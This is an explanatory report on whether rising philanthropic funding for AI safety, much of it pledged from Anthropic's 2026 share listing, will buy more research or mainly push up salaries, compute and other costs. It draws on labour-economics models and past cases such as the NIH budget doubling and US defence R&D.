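# Do growing AI safety budgets buy more work or higher salaries and costs?

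## What does AI safety money buy, and why might prices rise?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the rest happens at nonprofits and universities that rely on grants and donations. Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have worked on making AI systems do what people intend, METR evaluates new models for risks, and Epoch AI tracks how fast AI is advancing. Other groups train newcomers or write policy proposals.

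All of this takes people, computing power ("compute") for experiments on AI models, and office space. The frontier labs want the same things and have far more money. So when donors give safety organisations much larger sums, some of the money may pay for more work and some may go to higher salaries, compute bills and rents. This split became a pressing matter in November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, because the company's founders and many of its staff have promised large parts of their holdings to charity.

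### Who pays, and for what

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and AI safety is only one of its causes. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from this fortune. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median safety grant has been about $23,000.

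Anyone who wants a yearly total has to build it from grant records. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the field's 2017 spending at about $9 million. In 2022 the four main funders gave roughly $117 million, including $73 million from Open Philanthropy and about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. By 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team alone was granting more than $140 million a year, up from $40 million in 2024, according to Julian Hazell, who works there. If Coefficient still supplied about half of the field's money, the 2025 total was around $280 million, or somewhat more including its policy grants.

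AI safety grants and donations to nonprofits, academics and independent researchers total roughly $300 million, with a wide margin of error either way. This excludes the labs' own safety teams and government research programmes. The figure counts grants when they are made, so it differs a little from money spent. For example, an $11 million grant made in 2021 to a research centre at Berkeley covered five years.

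Published accounts show only roughly how organisations divide their budgets. In tax returns available in 2023, wages made up about 63 per cent of total expenses at MIRI and 30 per cent at Redwood. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add some 30 per cent to a salary, which would bring staff costs to about 81 per cent of MIRI's budget and 39 per cent of Redwood's. The rest covered compute, offices, travel, events and other costs, which these figures do not separate. The staff share differed by a factor of two between organisations doing similar work, so these figures do not establish a typical budget. A common rule of thumb is that an employee costs an organisation twice their gross salary in total, which would put staff at about 65 per cent of the budget if taxes and benefits again add 30 per cent.

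### Nominal and real budgets

These shares determine how much a pay rise reduces the work a budget can fund. A nominal budget is an amount in dollars. A real budget is that amount adjusted for changes in input costs, meaning the prices of the staff, compute and office space an organisation needs, so it measures how much work the money can buy.

Suppose donors double an organisation's income from $10 million to $20 million, while its researchers' pay rises by 30 per cent and its other prices stay the same. If researchers' pay made up 80 per cent of the original budget, the same inputs now cost 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.24 times as much, so $20 million buys what $16.1 million used to buy. The nominal budget has grown by 100 per cent and the real budget by 61 per cent. If researchers' pay made up only 40 per cent of the original budget, the same inputs cost 1.12 times as much, and the real budget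 grows by 79 per cent.

The worry about the coming money is that the real safety budget may rise by less than nominal spending. This is a weaker claim than that the money will be wasted, since the extra $10 million in the example would buy nothing only if input costs doubled along with the budget. How far pay rises depends on the supply elasticity of researchers, which is the percentage by which the labour on offer grows when pay goes up by 1 per cent. Measuring costs with a fixed bundle of inputs leaves out any improvement in the people whom higher pay attracts.

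Coefficient's technical grants grew from $40 million to $140 million, which provides a small test of whether larger budgets buy more work. Hazell judged that the grants' impact per dollar stayed about the same. The team making them tripled in size over that growth, and by his account the earlier limit was the number of people available to find and assess projects. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a grantmaker's opinion of his own team's grants, and nobody involved measured what happened to salaries.

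### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the offering consisted of 980 million shares and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue to staff and others.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on the filing. An Associated Press story on KSL valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. The share counts in the amended prospectus, reproduced in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, support that figure. The seven hold about 1.70 billion shares, worth $141 billion at $83 each, and 80 per cent of that is $113 billion.

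Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts with its own stock. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's report that the match is three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion. Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares, worth about $46 billion at the offer price, for pledges made before 30 September.

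Anthropic has also committed shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose stake increases as the company grows. The fund starts with 5 per cent of the company, or nearly 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at $83 a share. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, which this report does not count as safety research.

These figures all measure wealth, but prices respond to yearly spending. Six months before the listing, Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known attempt to estimate that spending from the wealth. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) adds up $220 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns 26 per cent of OpenAI), $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. If the holders spend 10 per cent of that $370 billion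 a year, they give away $37 billion. If the valuations double and the rate rises to 15 per cent, they give away around $100 billion.

Ransohoff presents this as a rough estimate of what donors would like to spend, and some of the inputs have already changed. Ransohoff assumed that Anthropic's founders owned 13 per cent of a $900 billion company. The prospectus implies that they own between 9 and 10 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion at listing, so their pledge is now worth more than $90 billion even though their stake is smaller. The estimate also leaves out the Public Benefit Fund.

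In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, estimated a similar pool of perhaps $400 billion. He thought giving 10 per cent a year was "not a crazy assumption", but warned that possible outcomes vary widely because they depend on the value of two volatile companies. The August 2026 essay *what if the third wave is a puddle* is more doubtful. It cites Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who notes that the very rich have tended to give about 1.2 per cent a year. On Ransohoff's pool, that would be $4.4 billion.

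The Swedish business site Dagens PS noted in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* that the founders' pledges are also voluntary and revocable. It added that the shares had slipped below the offer price within a week of the listing.

### How much of it will reach AI safety?

Nobody knows how much donors will give to AI safety, and Ransohoff's figure covers giving to every cause. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) narrows the amount down in steps, from donors' gross assets to the part they can turn into cash, the part of that they pay out each year, and the part of the payout that goes to safety. The last part is the hardest to guess. As one precedent, Open Philanthropy had put about 12 per cent of its giving into AI safety up to 2023. The table applies that share, along with shares of 1 and 5 per cent, to Ransohoff's $370 billion, at the sceptics'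 payout rate and at hers. The two lower shares are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Paid out each year | 1% goes to AI safety | 5% goes to AI safety | 12% goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% ($4.4 billion) | $44 million | $222 million | $533 million |
| 10% ($37 billion) | $370 million | $1.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The AI safety field spends about $300 million a year. The new money in the bottom row would more than double that at the low end and multiply it by about fifteen at the high end. The amount in the top left corner would barely change the total.

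Many causes compete for this money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expected large parts to go to political campaigns, global health charities and safety nonprofits whose work suits Anthropic's own approach. Organisations that campaign to halt AI development would probably receive little. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money mainly to global health, to $1 billion.

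### When the money arrives, and who else gets rich

Most of the money is not yet available because Anthropic, like most newly listed companies, has a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling shares for a set period. According to the prospectus schedule reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 316 million shares became eligible for sale on the first trading day, and about 1.6 billion will have become eligible by early February 2027. A further release of up to 1.7 billion shares follows the annual results, and another of up to 3 billion follows the first-quarter results, by mid-May at the latest.

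Staff also face limits on selling their shares. Mint reported that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, they must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, price and date in advance, often by 60 days. The Associated Press reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

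A gift of shares may then go unspent for a while. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction immediately and lets them choose the recipients later. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) complained that money accumulates in these accounts, whereas private foundations must pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. Ransohoff is less worried because donor-advised funds pay out 20 to 25 per cent a year on average. Somebody also has to assess the applications, and Hazell has estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world do that seriously for AI safety.

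Salaries at safety nonprofits in late 2026 may therefore reflect a little of the surge's effect, but they cannot reflect all of it. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and donors who expect the surge have a reason to spend before it comes. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that a dollar does more good now if charities will soon have plenty of money. Berger has said that Coefficient wants to spend faster because of these trends.

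The share wealth also affects prices by enriching the people safety nonprofits want to hire. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many will become millionaires as they sell their shares. This could raise or lower their reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they would accept a given job. Employees with enough savings can afford to take a nonprofit salary, but those whose shares are still vesting (becoming fully theirs in stages) give up more by leaving as the share price climbs, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer in return. Donations and the value of a lab job thus tend to rise and fall together. When Anthropic's share price rises, a safety organisation may receive more money just as the researchers it wants cost more to hire.

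Some organisations could face higher salaries without receiving the new donations. METR does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, and told Transformer that it has been even stricter in practice, to stay impartial about the companies it examines. If new donations push up the pay of evaluation researchers elsewhere, METR must match the increase with money from other sources or hire fewer people. Its real budget could therefore fall even in a year when the field's nominal spending doubles.

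## When budgets grow, how much goes into prices and how much into work?

The money a field spends on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay, so higher spending can mean more researchers, higher pay or some of each. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used this identity to criticise American policymakers for subsidising research without checking that the number of scientists and engineers would rise. In his extreme case, nobody new can join the profession and all the extra money goes into pay. Real professions are less rigid than that, but Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that federal research spending did raise scientists' wages.

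### The effect of a doubled budget

How the money divides depends on the supply elasticity of the researchers. A standard way to write labour supply is

L = A × w^ε

where L is the amount of labour on offer, w is pay, ε is the supply elasticity and A is a constant that reflects the size of the workforce. Spending on staff is E = w × L. Putting the first equation into the second gives E = A × w^(1+ε). Solving this for pay, and then for labour, gives

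w = (E/A)^(1/(1+ε))

L = A × (E/A)^(ε/(1+ε))

So pay is proportional to E^(1/(1+ε)) and labour to E^(ε/(1+ε)). The exponents add up to 1 and are the shares of spending growth that go to pay and labour.

Suppose ε is 0.5, so that a 1 per cent pay rise brings in 0.5 per cent more labour. The exponents are then two-thirds for pay and one-third for labour. When the budget doubles, pay rises by 59 per cent (2^(2/3) = 1.59) and labour by 26 per cent (2^(1/3) = 1.26). If ε is 2, doubling the budget buys 59 per cent more labour at 26 per cent higher pay. The table adds other elasticities and a budget that grows fifteenfold, which is roughly how much AI safety budgets would grow under the highest of the earlier estimates of new money.

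| Supply elasticity ε | Pay, budget doubled | Labour, budget doubled | Pay, budget × 15 | Labour, budget × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100% | no change | × 15 | no change |
| 0.5 | +59% | +26% | × 6.1 | × 2.5 |
| 1 | +41% | +41% | × 3.9 | × 3.9 |
| 2 | +26% | +59% | × 2.5 | × 6.1 |
| 10 | +7% | +88% | × 1.3 | × 11.7 |

None of these elasticities is an estimate for safety researchers, but the table shows that the elasticity matters more as the budget grows. When the budget doubles, labour rises by 26 per cent if ε = 0.5 and by 59 per cent if ε = 2. When the budget grows to fifteen times its original size, labour grows to two and a half times its original level if ε = 0.5 and to six times if ε = 2.

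E in these formulas is the whole field's spending on staff, which may rise by less than new donors give. Romer treats this as a separate problem, citing Scott Wallsten's finding that firms with grants from a US small-business research programme seemed to use them in place of other funds, with little or no net increase in research spending. If Coefficient Giving moved some of its own money to other causes as Anthropic's donors arrived, safety spending would rise by less than the new gifts, and pay would rise by less too.

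### Why a small buyer moves prices less

AI safety is a minor employer for many of the kinds of people it hires, but the calculation so far treats it as the only one. An engineer who can run machine-learning experiments could also work for a frontier lab, a bank or a start-up. When safety organisations offer higher pay, they attract some people who would not otherwise do this kind of work and draw others away from other employers, who hire fewer people as pay rises.

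Suppose that 50 of a pool of 1,000 machine-learning engineers work in AI safety and 950 work elsewhere. Suppose also that the supply elasticity ε for the whole pool is 0.5, and that other employers cut their staff by 1 per cent when pay rises by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent pay rise then brings 5 more people into the pool, and other employers cut 9.5. Safety organisations can therefore hire 14.5 more people, or 29 per cent of their original 50. This means the field faces a supply elasticity of 29, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool.

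In general, if the field employs a share s of the pool and other employers' demand has an elasticity of η (in absolute value), the field faces an elasticity of

ε/s + η(1 − s)/s

With s = 5 per cent, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, this is 10 + 19 = 29. Competition lawyers use the reciprocal of this expression to judge how far a large buyer can push down the prices it pays. Stucke's *Buyer Power* gives Blair and Harrison's Buying Power Index as s/(ε + η(1 − s)), the percentage by which a buyer can move a price away from its competitive level. For the engineers in this example, the index is about 3 per cent.

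Doubling the safety budget barely raises these engineers' pay. Suppose all 1,000 earn $200,000, for a total wage bill of $200 million, of which safety organisations pay $10 million. When η is 1, other employers keep spending $190 million even if salaries change. Doubling the safety budget therefore raises total spending by 5 per cent, to $210 million, and pay rises by 3.3 per cent (1.05^(2/3) = 1.033). The safety organisations' staff grows from 50 to about 97. In this market, AI safety is close to being a price-taker, a buyer too small to move the market price.

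About two-thirds of the added staff come from other employers. Economists call it crowding out when new spending raises the price of an input and other buyers use less of it. Romer considers this a drawback of government grants, because moving scientists between firms helps only if the government chooses projects better than the market does. A safety donor may see it differently, because the gift is meant to move engineers from work such as advertising software to safety research. The donor gains less if an engineer was already doing safety research at a frontier lab.

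The price-taker argument weakens as the field grows. If the safety budget in this example rose fifteenfold, the pool's wage bill would rise from $200 million to $340 million and pay would rise by 42 per cent. Safety organisations would then employ 44 per cent of the pool, and their own spending would be one of the main influences on its pay.

It is also much weaker for people whose skills are mainly useful in AI safety. Many companies employ good engineers, but few people can choose a promising direction in safety research, build a team around it and tell whether the results mean anything. Suppose safety organisations already employ 60 per cent of the people who can lead research in this way. The next table compares these research leads with engineers when the field doubles its spending on each group, with η = 1 throughout.

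| Group | Field's share s | Elasticity of the pool ε | Elasticity facing the field | Pay | People employed by the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 5% | 0.5 | 29 | +3% | +94% |
| Research leads | 60% | 0.5 | 1.5 | +37% | +46% |
| Research leads, if few can be trained | 60% | 0.1 | 0.8 | +53% | +30% |

All the shares and elasticities here are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes. In the last case, the field has 94 per cent more engineers but only 30 per cent more leads. Because engineers and leads work together, each lead has to direct about one and a half times as many people as before. Hiring an engineer costs almost the same as it did, but some of the engineers may have little useful work to do.

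Other people's spending can still raise a price-taker's costs. If the companies in the engineers' example doubled their wage budgets while safety funding stayed flat, everyone's pay would rise by 56 per cent and safety organisations could afford 32 engineers instead of 50. Rising salaries at safety nonprofits therefore do not prove that donors pushed pay up. The labs may have done so, in which case pay would have risen even without the new donations.

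### How interchangeable are the jobs?

The formula for a small buyer assumes that every job in the pool is equally attractive at the same pay. Real jobs differ, and Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, note that employers gain some power over wages when workers do not see their jobs as perfect substitutes. ("Monopsony" is the buyers' equivalent of monopoly.) They collected 1,320 estimates, from 53 studies, of the supply elasticity that individual employers face. An employer with this power can pay less than its rivals and still keep some of its staff, but it has to raise pay to grow. This may describe AI safety well. The people who care most about the work have probably joined already, at modest salaries, and the next recruits may be less keen and want more money.

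Lehr (2026), in *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?*, measured how much inventors' pay rises when companies listed on the US stock market employ more of them. Lehr combined patent records with company accounts to work out each firm's inventor workforce and pay, and used stock returns to identify times when a firm wanted more inventors. On average, employing 1 per cent more inventors meant paying them 0.38 per cent more, a supply elasticity of about 2.6. Among firms with an above-median research workforce, the pay increase was 0.67 per cent, an elasticity of 1.5. Among smaller firms, the pay increase was roughly zero.

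This method is sound only if a rising share price affects inventors' pay solely through hiring. If companies also reward their inventors after a good year, the supply of inventors would look less elastic than it is. Even so, large and small employers differ as the price-taker argument predicts, which suggests that a single safety nonprofit could add staff without raising pay much.

That is less reassuring when donors expand many nonprofits at once. Each is small, but together they may be the main employer of people who want to do safety research outside a company. As Romer says of research grants, one firm can use its grant to hire more scientists, but firms cannot all do so if the number of scientists is fixed.

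### What one more hire costs

When an organisation has to raise pay to attract new staff, hiring them costs more than their salaries. Suppose it employs 50 people at $200,000 each and wants ten more, who will come only for $230,000. If it pays everyone the same, its wage bill rises from $10 million to $13.8 million. The extra $3.8 million is $380,000 per new hire, of which $230,000 is the new hire's salary and $150,000 pays for raises to existing staff.

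The $380,000 is the marginal cost of a hire, meaning the total amount one more person adds to the wage bill. McGraw Hill's textbook note *Monopsony* gives the general formula as w + L × w′, where w is current pay per person, L is the number of staff and w′ is the amount by which pay must rise to attract one more. This equals w × (1 + 1/elasticity), where elasticity is that of the labor supply facing the employer. For staff on $200,000, an elasticity of 29 gives a marginal cost of about $207,000. Lehr's average elasticity for listed companies implies $276,000, and the figure for listed companies with larger research staffs implies $334,000.

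These calculations depend on the organisation paying everyone the same. In the example in OpenStax's *Wages and Employment in an Imperfectly Competitive Labor Market*, the employer likewise chooses its total number of workers at once instead of hiring them one after another. An organisation that could pay the ten new hires $230,000 and keep everyone else on $200,000 would spend only $230,000 per hire. Stucke says more generally that a powerful buyer may be able to pay each seller only the minimum that seller will accept.

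Small organisations whose staff know one another's salaries may find it hard to pay new hires more without also raising existing salaries. In a 2017 survey, leaders in the effective altruism movement, from which much of the AI safety field grew, were asked how they might spend more money on attracting talent. About a third were concerned that if they paid a new hire more, they would have to give existing staff raises to avoid resentment.

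Published salary offers can therefore understate what growth costs a donor. Someone who looked only at the ten new contracts would conclude that $3.8 million should have paid for 16 people.

### A cost index for a safety organisation

The earlier example of a real budget split costs into researchers' pay and everything else. A cost index can give each input a weight of its own. With illustrative weights of 70 per cent for pay, 20 per cent for compute and 10 per cent for rent, and with each price set to 1 in the starting year, the index is

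0.7 × pay + 0.2 × compute price + 0.1 × rent

Suppose an organisation's income again doubles from $10 million to $20 million, but pay rises by 59 per cent, as it did with ε = 0.5, and other prices stay the same. The index is 0.7 × 1.59 + 0.3 = 1.41, so $20 million buys what $14.2 million bought before, a real increase of 42 per cent. If pay rises by only 3.3 per cent, as it did for the engineers, the index is 1.02 and the real budget grows by 95 per cent. Cheaper compute can offset higher pay, but with these weights the price of compute would have to fall by 35 per cent to cancel a 10 per cent pay rise.

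Fixed weights slightly overstate the loss of purchasing power, because an organisation can buy more of whatever has not risen in price. If it doubles every line of its budget in the first case, it gets 26 per cent more labour and twice as much compute and office space. At the original prices that would have cost $14.8 million, slightly more than the index's $14.2 million. Whether the organisation is better off depends on whether its researchers can use 59 per cent more compute each. Romer considers the same defence of research subsidies, that the money can at least buy more equipment, and replies that subsidising the equipment directly would be cheaper. A safety donor could do this by giving compute instead of cash.

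The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, already has an index of this kind for medical research. The index's annual change indicates how much NIH's budget must change to keep its purchasing power (NIH, *Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI)*, 2025). Sekar and Angert (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, report that NIH funding rose by 3 to 9 per cent every year from 2016 to 2023. After adjusting for the index, however, they estimate that its 2026 funding is 10.3 per cent below the 2003 peak. An index like this measures how much costs have risen but not why, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of a funder's own spending on costs from that of everyone else's.

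### Why supply responds slowly

The supply elasticity also depends on how long people have had to respond. In the first months after a pay rise, a field can recruit only those who already have the skills or can learn them quickly. Others need years of training. According to Romer, a US doctorate costs a student four to eight years of forgone earnings. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* adds that supply may respond slowly because students don't know which fields are opening up or because workers need substantial retraining to change fields.

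Suppose ε is 0.2 in the first year and 2 after a decade, and again treat the field as the only employer. A budget that doubles and stays doubled buys 12 per cent more labour in the first year, at 78 per cent higher pay. After a decade it buys 59 per cent more labour than before the doubling, at 26 per cent higher pay. If the funding lasted, a donor who judged it by its first year would badly underestimate what it could achieve.

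Evidence from engineering suggests that higher salaries can greatly increase the supply of workers in the long run. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, studied US petroleum engineers, whose starting salaries jumped in the 2000s as oil prices rose and an older generation retired. Universities produced four times as many petroleum engineering graduates in 2013 as in 2003, almost all of them US students. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found enrolment in engineering "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

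Romer was more pessimistic. He pointed out that US universities awarded no more undergraduate engineering degrees in 1995 than in 1981, and argued that universities ration places on science courses when demand rises. Petroleum engineering is a clearer test of how students respond to pay, since its salaries clearly rose, but it is a small field that people can enter with a four-year degree. According to the National Academies' chapter, the lags are much longer for people with doctorates. Safety research needs both kinds of people. Experienced engineers may be able to move into it fairly quickly, but good research leads probably take much longer to develop.

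Slow training can also make pay overshoot. Kuehn and Salzman describe how a shortage of engineers can raise wages considerably and start a cobweb cycle, in which high pay attracts many students, who all graduate a few years later and push pay down, which discourages the next group. Ryoo and Rosen found that engineering students look further ahead than this and are less likely to enrol if they expect a crowded market when they graduate. If people considering AI safety think the same way, a rise in pay that depends on Anthropic's share price may attract fewer of them than one they expect to last.

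Hiring from abroad can shorten the wait. According to a National Academies appendix, temporary work visas let the number of engineers in the United States adjust within about a year. Foreign students also responded strongly in Romer's figures. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded each year to non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000.

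### When is higher pay a loss?

From society's point of view, a pay rise at a safety nonprofit is mostly a transfer from donors to researchers, who can spend the money, save it or give it away. Stucke similarly distinguishes the wealth that powerful buyers take from sellers by paying low prices from the separate loss that occurs if less is produced. A donor who wants more safety work still sees the pay rise as a cost, unless it buys something besides the researcher's presence.

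Higher pay might buy more effort or better people. If pay rises by 30 per cent and each researcher does 10 per cent more useful work as a result, a unit of work costs only 18 per cent more (1.3/1.1 = 1.18). Higher pay might also stop people from leaving. Suppose that ten of the 50 staff on $200,000 leave each year, and that replacing each one costs $100,000 in recruitment and lost time. A 5 per cent raise for everyone would cost $500,000 a year, and if it halved departures it would save the same amount.

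In the hiring example, the raises to existing staff are the spending most likely to be a pure loss to the donor. Those 50 people were already working for $200,000 each, and the organisation paid them another $1.5 million in total in order to hire ten newcomers. If all 50 would have stayed and worked just as well without the raises, the donor got nothing for that money.

Even when salaries stay flat, each dollar can buy less research. According to the National Academies' chapter, employers who face a shortage of workers may accept less talented or less qualified people, which can mean fewer breakthroughs, more errors and more supervision. A cost index based on salaries would not rise in such a case.

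## What happened when other research fields received much more money?

US federal spending on research and development (R&D) fell after the space race, rose under President Reagan and fell again when the Cold War ended. Swings like these show how researchers' pay responds when a very large funder changes its budget. Goolsbee compared federal R&D spending with scientists' and engineers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. He found the largest pay rises in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

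His data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a Forbes ASAP magazine column about his work. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A strong economy would probably have raised civil engineers' pay too, so the contrast suggests that defence money was the cause. It does not separate research money from other defence spending, because a government that funds more military research may also buy more aircraft and weapons in the same years, which takes engineers to make.

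Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research R&D policy produces may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Suppose research spending rises by 15 per cent and an economist counts all of that as extra research. If that estimate is 50 per cent too high, research really rises by only about 10 per cent, and higher pay accounts for the remaining third of the spending increase. If it is 30 per cent too high, higher pay accounts for a little under a quarter. Forbes ASAP went further, claiming that "most of the money" had gone to higher salaries, which these figures do not support.

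Goolsbee also argued that federal money directly crowds out private research. In the passage the column quotes, computer manufacturers without federal funding have to pay their electrical engineers more because government research needs the same people.

### Do companies spend more or less of their own money?

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) also studied defence money, in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, and reached a more encouraging conclusion. They asked whether companies spend more or less of their own money on R&D after the government puts more into their industry. One dataset covers 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. The other follows about 12,600 French firms at various times between 1980 and 2015.

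A simple comparison could mislead, because governments might favour industries that are already growing or prop up those that have fallen behind. Moretti and colleagues therefore used only the changes in public funding that they could predict from national defence budgets, which change with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. Aerospace always depends more on military research money than textiles does, so when a country's defence budget rises, they can predict how much extra each industry will get from its usual share. That prediction has little to do with how well the industry is doing at the time.

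In the OECD data, a 10 per cent increase in public funding led companies to spend about 5 per cent more of their own money on R&D the following year. Among individual French firms, the increase was 1.2 per cent. The OECD estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defence R&D in US aerospace in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of extra private R&D. Both estimates are imprecise, because the OECD elasticity is 0.518 with a standard error of 0.204, which is consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 1 to 9 per cent, and the French result is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

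Economists call this crowding in. A government contract may pay for a laboratory that a company then uses for its own projects, or help a company do research that it could not borrow enough to fund itself. Other companies in the industry may also build on the discoveries.

But some of the extra spending could be wage inflation. If government contracts raise researchers' pay by 5 per cent, a company that keeps the same staff spends 5 per cent more on them, and a study of spending would count this as crowding in.

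Wage inflation probably doesn't explain the whole effect. In the average country in the OECD data, public money pays for about 9.5 per cent of the R&D that businesses carry out. Suppose all spending on this R&D went on pay, the supply of researchers were completely fixed, and companies cut their research staff by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in pay. A 10 per cent increase in public funding would then raise pay by 1.7 per cent and companies' own spending by 0.9 per cent, well short of 5 per cent.

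Inflation could matter much more where the government is a large buyer. In US aerospace, public money paid for about 45 per cent of business R&D in 2002. On the same assumptions, a 10 per cent increase in public funding there would raise pay by 6 per cent and private spending by 3 per cent.

Moretti and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the number of R&D workers and their average salary in place of spending. In the OECD data, both rose, but employment rose more than pay. In France, employment rose roughly in line with R&D spending, and pay rose much less. They think this is consistent with an elastic supply of labour, perhaps because researchers can move in from other industries or countries.

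This is encouraging, but most of it comes from simple regressions that do not account for how governments choose industries. When Moretti and colleagues used predicted defence spending instead, the French industry data showed a similar pattern, but the OECD and French firm-level estimates were too imprecise to support a conclusion. Their measure of pay is also crude. It is the total cost of R&D staff divided by their number, so hiring many junior researchers could hold the average down even if all existing staff got raises. The journal version, *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023), still puts the increase in private R&D at 5 to 6 per cent.

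### Counting researchers instead of dollars

Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, measured how subsidies and tax incentives affected the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in the business sectors of OECD countries between 1980 and 2005. They concluded that both were effective. A pay rise cannot by itself increase the number of researchers, so this is better evidence of extra work than a rise in spending. It doesn't show how much pay rose at the same time or whether the new researchers were as good as the old ones. Thomson and Jensen also concede that companies may relabel existing work as research to claim a tax break, although they think this is less likely to distort headcounts than spending.

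Thomson and Jensen also discuss a 2008 study of 17 OECD countries by Wolff and Reinthaler, who found that public support raised R&D spending by roughly 20 per cent more than it raised R&D employment. For example, spending might rise by 12 per cent and employment by 10 per cent. If higher wages explain the whole gap, they account for about a sixth of the growth in spending. Thomson and Jensen point out that companies might instead have bought more equipment per researcher, in which case wages account for less.

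Comparing pay at subsidised and unsubsidised firms can miss wage inflation altogether. If all the firms hire from the same pool of workers, a subsidy to some of them raises pay at all of them, and there is no difference between the two groups to find.

Studies of individual firms can still detect pay rises that are specific to the subsidised employer. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) used data on firms from 1997 to 2004 to study a Dutch scheme that covers part of companies' R&D wages through the tax system. They found that when the fraction of the wage it covered rose by 1 per cent, researchers' wages rose by 0.2 per cent in the short run and 0.24 per cent in the long run.

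The share of extra subsidy that goes into wages depends on the starting subsidy rate, so this elasticity does not mean that a fifth of the subsidy went into wages. Suppose the scheme covers 40 per cent of a €50,000 salary and the government raises this to 44 per cent. The subsidy rate has risen by a tenth, so the salary rises by 2 per cent, or €1,000. At the old salary, the extra subsidy is worth €2,000, so the raise absorbs half of it. If the rate had risen from 20 to 22 per cent, the extra subsidy would be worth only €1,000 and the raise would absorb all of it.

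Lokshin and Mohnen used a wage-sharing model, in which workers receive part of their employer's gains. Something similar could happen at a safety nonprofit that has just announced a large grant. Its staff may expect a raise because they know it can afford one, even if pay elsewhere has not changed.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, NIH's annual budget grew from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the episode as a warning for other fields in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* They put the increase at 76 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, compared with 40 per cent over the previous decade, and at 66 per cent using the biomedical price index.

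Research costs therefore rose about 6 per cent more than consumer prices over the five years. Some of that extra rise would probably have happened anyway, since wages usually grow faster than consumer prices. So the doubling seems to have had only a modest effect on the costs the index measures.

This effect is surprisingly small for a funder that Freeman and Van Reenen call "the 800-pound gorilla" of biomedical research. A likely reason is that biomedicine already had many trained people waiting for better jobs. The life sciences had 0.54 postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts) for every tenured academic in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but only 20 to 30 per cent could expect to in the 2000s. Laboratories could also hire from abroad. Much of the increase in postdocs during the doubling came from people born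 outside the United States, about half of whom had also earned their doctorates outside the country.

Even so, the number of researchers grew much less than the budget. During the doubling, the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13 per cent and the number of biology postdocs by 18 per cent. The number of principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, barely changed. The headcounts include scientists with other funding, so their growth should not match the budget's exactly, but the gap is large.

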